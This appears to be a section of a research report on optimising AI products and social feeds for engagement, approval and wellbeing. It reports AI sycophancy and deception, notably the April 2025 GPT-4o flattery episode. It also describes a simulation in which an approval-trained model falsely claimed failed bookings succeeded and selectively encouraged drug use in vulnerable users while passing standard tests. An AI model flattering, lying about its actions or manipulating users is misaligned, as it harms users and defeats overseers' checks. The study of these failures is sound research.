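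Surveys have their own bias, since people may say they want worthier news than they would read. An angry reply is also sometimes deliberate, and Dana may be glad that she saw the politician's jibe and replied to it. Neither clicks nor survey answers directly measure what is good for someone, so when they disagree, a designer needs another reason to favor one of them.

### Whose engagement counts

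Audits compare posts, so they cannot show how using a particular feed for weeks affects people. William Brady and colleagues could test this on Bluesky because the platform lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

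The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable other users in their network found toxic posts, but the university's two accounts of the study differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated this.

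Even so, these users did not post, like or share differently from the others. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). A small group of very active people both wrote such posts and responded to them, and the algorithm spread the results to everybody else. The problem lies in how the feed combines people's engagement, as well as in using engagement as the measure. A feed that learns from total engagement gives people influence in proportion to their activity. Someone who replies fifty times a day counts as much as fifty people who reply once, and someone who reads quietly hardly counts. Even if engagement perfectly reflected what each person wanted, this would be an odd way to combine the wants of many people, and probably no one would defend it if a company proposed it openly.

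After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This counts against the usual defence of engagement ranking, that people would be bored without it. The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kellogg Insight says the diversified algorithm only turned down the most extreme accounts and made no decisions about content, whereas Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern's description is right, lower toxicity was partly built into the feed, though greater enjoyment was not built in under either description. The evidence is also limited because Bluesky's users lean left and the study covered only two months.

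### Effects on political attitudes

Many people worry that engagement ranking sets citizens against each other. The evidence that it does so lastingly is weaker than the evidence about its effect on the content people see. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced people's algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

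Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest one reason why switching off a feed's algorithm might have so little measured effect. In 2023 they randomly assigned users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had not used the algorithm before, switching it on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable rose by 5.5 percentage points. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these opinions.

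The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. People new to the algorithm started following conservative activists it had shown them, and people who already followed such accounts kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only switches feeds off would miss this. The behaviour a feed learns from is therefore partly a product of the feed, which weakens the case for treating that behaviour as the user's own preference.

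Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Nor did either significantly affect life satisfaction, so the newcomers used X more without being measurably better off. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a more targeted experiment, in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds did change affective polarisation. A feed's content may matter more for polarisation than whether an algorithm orders it. None of these experiments can detect effects on a whole society. For example, if engagement ranking changes what politicians and journalists write, people with chronological feeds also see those changes.

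### Leaving alone and leaving together

A company can answer complaints about single posts by arguing that people would stop coming back if the feed were bad for them. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* by paying a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Typical users wanted around $100 to do so. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, felt better by 0.09 SD, and chose to use Facebook less once the four weeks were over. They also knew less about the news. The gain in wellbeing is small, but the $100 would suggest that deactivating makes users worse off.

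Political effects are again hard to find. The 2018 trial found a modest fall in polarisation on political issues. In a much larger trial before the 2020 election, Allcott and other researchers had people leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the effects on polarisation were close to zero.

Whether people want to leave a platform also depends on whether others leave too. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on leaving alone and on leaving with everyone else. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

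If we set the value of the present situation, with everyone on TikTok, at zero, then being the only one to leave is worth −$59 to a student and everyone leaving is worth +$28. A student who is off TikTok would therefore be $87 better off if the others were off it too. Staying is sensible for each student, because leaving alone would make them worse off, and a company that watches only this decision will conclude that students value the product. Their behaviour doesn't show that they would prefer everyone to leave, because no individual can choose that, and better predictions of individual behaviour would not reveal it. The dollar values are averages over students, and answers about a hypothetical world without TikTok may be less reliable than answers about one's own account, but the $87 gap is large.

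### A bad proxy or a bad measure

The evidence against engagement ranking is about satisfaction, so it does not show that satisfying people is the wrong aim for a feed. Users rated the political posts lower, enjoyed Bluesky more with another feed, felt better after a month without Facebook, and would have paid for TikTok to go away. A welfarist can accept all of these findings and say the companies measured welfare badly. The remedy would then be a better proxy, perhaps one that uses surveys.

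Welfarists can also account for harm to people other than the user. If a feed shows Dana a hostile post because she will argue with it, the post also harms the people it attacks, and their welfare belongs in the total. Leaving them out of the objective is a different mistake from choosing the wrong thing to measure.

Stanford HAI's *Tuning our algorithmic amplifiers* raises a different objection, that engagement, surveys and wellbeing measures all concern individual values, and that designers who care about societal values must model them directly. This may well be right as engineering, since no survey about a single post will pick up its tiny, delayed effect on the health of a democracy. But a welfarist can also want a separate term for democracy in the ranking objective, simply because people live better in a democracy.

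The case against welfarism has to start from a feed that satisfies people. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline moved in that direction by giving users more of what they asked for, partly by removing posts by their opponents. If a company perfected it, so that Dana was entirely content with a feed in which nobody disagreed with her, she could no longer use the feed to learn what the other side thinks or to reply. Someone who counts capabilities would call this a loss even if she never missed it, and would add that the feed had helped shape the wants it now satisfied. The remedy would be to give her the option of hearing opponents without making her use it.

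Harsanyi would reply that Dana's true, fully informed preferences might include hearing from the other side. If they do, the perfected feed fails by the welfarist's own standard and the two views agree. They disagree only if she would still prefer the closed feed after learning what it leaves out and nobody else is worse off for it, in which case the welfarist must say that nothing is wrong.

No study described here tested a feed like that. The research on engagement ranking is therefore strong evidence against using engagement as a proxy, but it tells us very little about whether welfarism is wrong. It does weaken the common argument that AI should aim for satisfaction because platforms already have the data.

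### Laws on addictive design

Companies may have little reason to change a feed that makes money. Jason Burton, who has tested alternative ranking methods, therefore suggests that regulation may be necessary, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026).

In October 2023, 33 American states jointly sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children using them compulsively. In 2024, New York passed the SAFE for Kids Act, which forbids platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent, and California passed a similar law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer every user at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.

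These statutes regulate the data that a feed uses more than the objective it is optimized for. New York's definition of an addictive feed depends on whether the platform selects posts using information about the user. It would probably cover a feed that ranked posts by a teenager's own answers to a values questionnaire, but not a chronological feed full of posts written to provoke anger. This focus on data makes the law easier to enforce, because a regulator can check which data go into a ranking without deciding what is good for users.

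The timing of a rule also matters. Europe's approach relies on people switching profiling off, often after years of using it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched off X's algorithm kept following the accounts it had led them to, and their opinions did not change.

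## Training assistants on user approval

A thumbs-up is better evidence of satisfaction than a click because it is a stated preference. User ratings also cost developers nothing, and they come from the people the assistant serves, unlike many of the comparisons that developers buy from contractors. But an assistant trained to earn approval can learn to flatter people or hide its mistakes, and it may change what they approve of.

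### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward used to train its models combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The developer decides how much weight each signal gets.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to review a weak business plan. A frank review scores 0.9 for accuracy and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering one scores 0.5 for accuracy and has a 90% chance. If the reward is accuracy plus *w* times the chance of a thumbs-up, the frank review gets the higher reward when *w* is 1, by 1.5 to 1.4. When *w* is 2, the flattering review gets the higher reward, by 2.3 to 2.1, although users' opinions of the two reviews haven't changed.

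These users are sincere, but their ratings still mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. People tend to like answers that support their existing views, and they usually rate an answer before its consequences appear. They also cannot see everything the assistant did, such as whether a booking went through. Paid raters have similar weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it. It may have a good deal of information about a user, which lets it adapt to that person's weaknesses.

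### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined changes to memory, the freshness of the training data and the use of feedback, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy,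 but it did not separate their effect from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and none of the automated tests used to approve releases tracked it. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which can all improve when a model flatters its users.

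By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, because it had decided that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Both accounts appeared within about a week of the rollback, so they cover what the company intended to do but not how well it worked. Blocking a release for bad behaviour limits what a model can do to win approval, whereas weighting long-term satisfaction keeps approval as the goal and measures it later, when the assistant may already have influenced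 it.

### Manipulating simulated users

Some months before the update, Williams and colleagues had tested in simulation what training on user approval could lead to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. They then trained it repeatedly on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the assistant learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

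In another test, users talked to the assistant as they might to a therapist, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful desires, such as a wish to take drugs. The model learned to recognise these users from what it knew of their character and to encourage those desires, while still giving everyone else sound advice. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When a system has many users, average approval can therefore rise even as the system harms the people least able to resist it.

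The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the assistant tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

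The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers decided how those users would award approval. The results therefore show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. The models were also small and are now old, although the same behaviour appeared in the larger Gemma-2 models the researchers tried.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Transcripts seldom show a person's real values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment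 potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with almost no potential, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds. An assistant that fails to correct a mistaken statistic shows mild potential for reality distortion, and one that confirms a delusion shows severe potential. When the rating was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user regretting a message that the assistant had drafted. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

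| Potential for | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

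These figures are rough. Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The differences between topics are large enough that some rating error would not erase them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

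In the conversations with potential for reality distortion, Claude agreed too readily with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. In many of the flagged conversations, users asked for a verdict or a script and accepted it with little resistance. Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements in this sample, but their method would miss anyone who regretted a decision and never returned to say so.

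Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, and the same was true for value judgements and actions. Approval was below average where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, but it remained above average where a user had apparently adopted a false belief.

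The lower approval offers only limited reassurance. The study often identified distorted judgements and actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly still held them and had no reason to complain, so ratings can be least informative when users have been misled most thoroughly.

The finding about approval is also limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated an answer that left the decision to them. People who rate conversations are also not typical users. The pattern held within each topic, so higher ratings for some topics, such as relationships, do not fully explain it. The data are consistent with users preferring disempowering answers but do not establish that they do. They show that a developer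 could not rely on low ratings to find these conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a broader reward would have the same fault. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then picked the best using a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking from more responses barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This suggests that a broader reward does not strongly favour such answers, as one might expect raw ratings to, but does not correct the problem either. However, the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

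A welfarist might reply that some people want to hand over decisions, and that an assistant serves them well by letting them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a real desire to defer. But the reply is weaker if the assistant helped create that desire. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very effective at satisfying wants it helped to induce.

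### When an assistant changes what people want

Reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed reward function *R* to score each step the system takes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the designer has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

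Suppose Eli uses the city's tutor for help with job applications, and in January he wants to learn to write his own letters. He still wants this in June if the tutor coaches him by commenting on his drafts, but if it ghostwrites the letters, by June he has stopped caring about learning and wants only finished letters. The table shows how he would score January and June under each policy, first by his original preferences and then by the altered ones.

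| Policy | By original preferences (January + June) | By altered preferences (January + June) |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Ghostwriting | 5 + 1 = 6 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| No tutor | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Eli's original preferences favour coaching by 12 to 6, and his altered ones favour ghostwriting by 17 to 6. The tutor, however, would receive the ratings he gives at the time. With coaching, he gives 4 in January and 8 in June, for a total of 12. With ghostwriting, he gives 5 in January and, because his preferences have changed by then, 9 in June, for a total of 14. A tutor trained on his approval would therefore ghostwrite. It would also ghostwrite if it counted only the January rating, because coaching is hard work and Eli likes the finished letter slightly better.

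Maximising satisfaction over a longer period can strengthen a system's incentive to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who would rate his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. The exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, exposing him gives a total of zero after two steps and a positive total from the third. They also prove a more general result for cases with a single, irreversible change of preferences. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than without it, a system that maximises satisfaction over a long enough period will always cause the change. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would not remove this incentive, though it could still help with faults that people come to resent, such as clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but later erodes trust.

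### Which of a person's preferences should count

A designer could judge an assistant's behavior by the preferences a person starts with. The tutor would then coach Eli, as he originally wanted. But if he had arrived wanting only finished letters, it would keep writing them even after he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would come to hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

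One variant judges the assistant by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows people's preferences to change as they grow older, but it gives a tutoring assistant no credit for anything it teaches them to value.

People often understand an experience better once they have had it, which is a reason to rely on their later preferences. But if each policy is judged by the preferences it produces, coaching scores 12 and ghostwriting 17, so the tutor is rewarded for changing Eli's preferences. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF resembles this approach, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

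A third answer is to allow only changes that the person would endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that developers should govern how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences, and should aim for changes that people endorse on reflection. It distinguishes passing wants from goals, identities and values, so Eli's liking for a quick letter need not outweigh his wish to become a competent writer. But whether Eli endorses a change may depend on when he is asked. In January he might reject a change that he would later be glad of, and by June, after months of ghostwriting, he may be happy with how he has changed. A designer who relies on endorsement alone must therefore still choose between his earlier and later preferences.

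Kanwal and Tran also require that changes be well grounded in evidence and free from manipulation, and these conditions seem to matter more. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that developers need to understand why a preference changed before deciding whether an AI system should follow it. Eli's new preference has a good claim to count if he gave up writing because he had weighed the time it took against other plans, but a much weaker one if he gave it up after the tutor told him he had no talent. A thumbs-up from him would not distinguish the two cases.

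The scores also can't show whether influence is good or bad, because the same numbers can describe either, as Carroll and colleagues point out. For example, a chatbot might help a heavy drinker stop wanting alcohol. By his original preferences, he might rate this at 6, compared with 8 for being left alone. By his new ones, he might rate it at 17. These scores are the same as in the ghostwriting example, but here most people would agree with the new preferences.

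Carroll and colleagues propose a rule meant to avoid this judgement. It permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant under every set of preferences they could come to have. Coaching passes because Eli rates it above having no tutor under both his original preferences (12 to 8) and his altered ones (6 to 4). Ghostwriting fails because under his original preferences he rates it at 6 and having no tutor at 8. But the rule is too cautious. If the altered Eli found coaching so tedious that he rated it at 3, both policies would fail and the tutor could do nothing. The rule would also forbid the drinker's chatbot. The researchers accept that in many settings inaction may be the only policy that passes, and conclude that all eight objectives they compared either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

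With many users, the choice also affects how a society's values develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changing conditions and with differences between people. An assistant that held millions of users to their initial preferences might slow changes they would otherwise have made together.

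Someone who counts capabilities has a reason to prefer coaching, whichever version of Eli is asked. After coaching, he can write a letter himself or get one from an assistant, while ghostwriting leaves him only the second option. But this reason holds only if writing letters is an ability worth protecting. Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowerment, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The city would have to decide whether writing letters is more like navigating by the stars or more like reading.

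## Using self-reported wellbeing to train and test AI products

A thumbs-up shows only what a person thinks of an answer. To find out how the person's life is going, developers can use questionnaires that psychologists designed to measure wellbeing. If developers randomly choose who gets a product and everyone later answers the same questions, the product probably caused any large enough difference between the groups. Users don't have to judge the assistant, or even notice that it has affected them, so a trial can detect harms that approval ratings miss.

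### Choosing what to ask and when

To find out whether its tutor improves learners' wellbeing, the city could ask them about life satisfaction, mood or loneliness. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, measures it with the Satisfaction With Life Scale, on which people rate five statements from 1 to 7 for a total between 5 and 35. Mood is how someone feels at the moment. Loneliness is a feeling of isolation, which people can have despite plenty of company, so researchers often ask about social contact separately. The city could also ask whether learners regret the time they spent with the tutor, a narrower question that is easier to connect to the product.

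Mood and satisfaction can move in different directions, since a hard lesson may lower someone's mood for an evening and still leave them more satisfied a year later. The city should therefore name its main outcome before it collects data. If it tested twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result even if the tutor had no effect.

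The timing of a survey also affects its results. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a chatbot's internal activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A company that surveyed people only after the first session would have overestimated the lasting appeal almost threefold. Companies have little guidance on how long to wait. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by a team running a live news recommender, reports that there is almost no published research on how long a change takes to affect users or how long the effect lasts.

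### Comparing the groups fairly

A trial compares a product with whatever the other group does instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had one group chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks, while the other group played word games. This separates the chatbot's effect from the effect of spending ten minutes a day on a device, but a chatbot that improves wellbeing more than word games do might still be worse than phoning a friend.

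People also drop out of trials, which can bias the results more than a poor questionnaire does. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, but the least happy 10% of its users quit the trial and nobody in the other group does. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, the remaining users will average about 0.2 SD higher than the other group, a larger difference than most chatbot trials have found. Researchers should therefore follow up people who stop using the product and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that took this approach, in which about 16% of chatbot users and 10% of the group without a chatbot did not finish. The method used for missing answers assumes that people who left resemble those who stayed and had given similar answers,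 which researchers cannot check from the answers alone.

### How many people a trial needs

Let *d* be the true difference between two groups in standard deviations, and *n* the number of people in each group. The estimated difference has a standard error of √(2/*n*). A result is significant in a two-sided 5% test if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 15.7/*d*².

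Asking the same questions before the trial lets researchers adjust for much of the variation between people. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the trial needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people as it would without the earlier answers.

| Effect to detect | People per group | With a baseline survey, *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 | 63 |
| 0.09 SD | 1,936 | 697 |
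| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 2,258 |
| 0.01 SD | 156,800 | 56,448 |

The effect in the second row is the gain in wellbeing from leaving Facebook for four weeks. Most academic trials of chatbots are too small to detect the effects in the last two rows. For example, in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) designed a Google DeepMind trial of personalised chatbots to detect effects of 0.30 SD on outcomes such as closeness and self-disclosure. They aimed for 380 people per group to get 90% power after correcting for testing several outcomes. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find 157,000 people per group, but getting them to answer a survey is harder.

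An average drop in wellbeing of only 0.01 SD could mean that 1% of users lost a full SD and everyone else was unaffected. Counting the people who become seriously worse is a better way to find this kind of harm. If 7% of users would cross a clinical threshold for depression anyway, and the product pushed another 1% across, about 10,900 people per group would be enough to detect it.

### Monitoring, approving releases or training

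A developer can use wellbeing surveys to monitor a product, decide whether to release it, or train it. Monitoring does not reward the system for changing users' answers, but it protects users only if somebody acts on the results.

If a company uses survey results to decide whether to release a product, and blocks only products that cause statistically significant harm, it benefits from running small trials. With 100 people per group and no baseline survey, a product that lowered wellbeing by 0.05 SD would fail only about 5% of the time. It would be safer to approve a product only if the trial rules out harm greater than some limit. With a limit of 0.05 SD, a trial of a harmless product would need 6,272 people per group to have an 80% chance of leading to approval.

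Most users never answer a survey, so survey answers alone provide too little data for training. Developers can train a second model to predict the missing answers. If users answer after 1% of ten million sessions, the developer has 100,000 answers. The second model learns how features of a session relate to these answers, then estimates an answer for each of the other 9.9 million sessions. This gives the main system a score to train on for every session. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) argues that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does, which makes even sparse answers valuable.

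People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024), a paper on asking users of a recommendation system whether they like what they see, corrects for this by weighting the answers. It uses another model to estimate each user's probability of responding, then weights each answer by one divided by that probability. Suppose a company shows a survey 500 times each to light and heavy users. Light users answer 10% of the time, and 80% of their answers are positive. Heavy users answer 40% of the time, and 50% of their answers are positive. The raw answers are 56% positive (140 of 250). Counting each light user's answer ten times and each heavy user's 2.5 times gives 65%, which is the correct average if the people who answered are typical of their group. If dissatisfied people close the survey and the model has no other sign that they are dissatisfied, the weights won't correct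 for their missing answers.

Even an accurate predictor can become unreliable once a system is optimised to score well on it. Suppose the tutor drafts 100 equally good lesson plans, and the predictor's errors are random with an SD of 0.2 points. The plan with the highest score will look, on average, half a point better than it is, because choosing the highest score favours plans that the predictor overrates. Training can also lead the tutor to exploit systematic errors. If learners who type "thank you" usually report good weeks, the predictor may score conversations higher when they include thanks, and the tutor may learn to prompt learners to thank it.

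A model trained to predict wellbeing also learns correlations that may not be causal. Learners who want help with French before a holiday probably report better weeks than learners who want help with letters about debt. A tutor rewarded for predicted wellbeing could raise its score by steering people away from the letters, although the learners with debts may need its help most. To prevent this, the developer would have to estimate how each response affects wellbeing by comparing similar people who received different responses, preferably assigned at random.

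The developer should also keep surveying a random sample of users whose answers never enter the training data. If predicted wellbeing rises and this group's reported wellbeing does not, the system is exploiting the predictor. This check does not detect a system that has learned to influence the reports, for instance by cheering people up just before a survey. Sending surveys at times the system cannot predict makes such influence harder.

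### What trials of chatbots have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first large trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. By the end, people were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less.

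We cannot tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in the trial used it. Loneliness can also vary with the time of year. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI wellbeing programme for students, loneliness fell over the semester even in the control group. The programme made it fall only slightly faster, with a standardised effect of 0.03.

Fang and colleagues found small differences between their nine randomised groups. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed. But the voices also led people to spend longer with the chatbot, so adjusting for time weakens the protection against bias that randomisation provides. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.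 This does not show that heavy use caused these problems, because people chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row or sent few messages, so the results describe those willing to talk to a chatbot almost every day for a month.

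*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether personal advice from a chatbot helps. In it, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The advice group's combined wellbeing score was 0.09 lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation and 0.02 lower at follow-up, where the plausible range ran from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. About 95% of participants returned, so dropout is unlikely to explain the follow-up result.

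People who followed the advice reported better wellbeing than those who did not, but this pattern was at least as strong in the hobby group, so it may not show that the advice worked. People who act on advice may already be ready to improve their lives, or they may report following the advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it.

Kirk and colleagues tested repeated use by having 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Making the chatbot more relationship-seeking improved people's mood just after conversations, but this effect faded over the month. The change had no measurable effect on emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, or on social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. About 23% of participants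 wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a group that an average wellbeing score does not reveal. The researchers estimate that there is one more such person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

These trials mainly compare one kind of chatbot use with another. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that little research compares using a chatbot with abstaining, but a few recent trials come closer. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only texting a person reduced loneliness, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting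 a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the reduction at around 9%. With about 100 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot, but it suggests that people lose a benefit if time with a chatbot replaces time with other people.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested how people are affected when they stop using AI assistants. The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users for people who used it at least fifteen minutes a day, then blocked AI assistants in the browsers of a randomly chosen group. That group became less lonely and socialised more. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary use can replace time with other people. It does not necessarily contradict the near-zero effects in the British trials, where people had short assigned conversations instead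 of their usual longer ones. But participants could tell that they had lost access, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Stopping may also affect people differently from never having started.

None of these trials lasted long enough to show the effects of years of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year. It linked sustained AI companionship with less human contact and, through that, lower wellbeing. The study was not randomised, and only 439 of 1,182 people answered the second survey.

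### Benchmarks for flourishing

Trials take weeks, but a developer can run a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which scores language models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. The paper counts a score of 90 or above as strong alignment with flourishing, and no model tested reached 90 on all seven dimensions.

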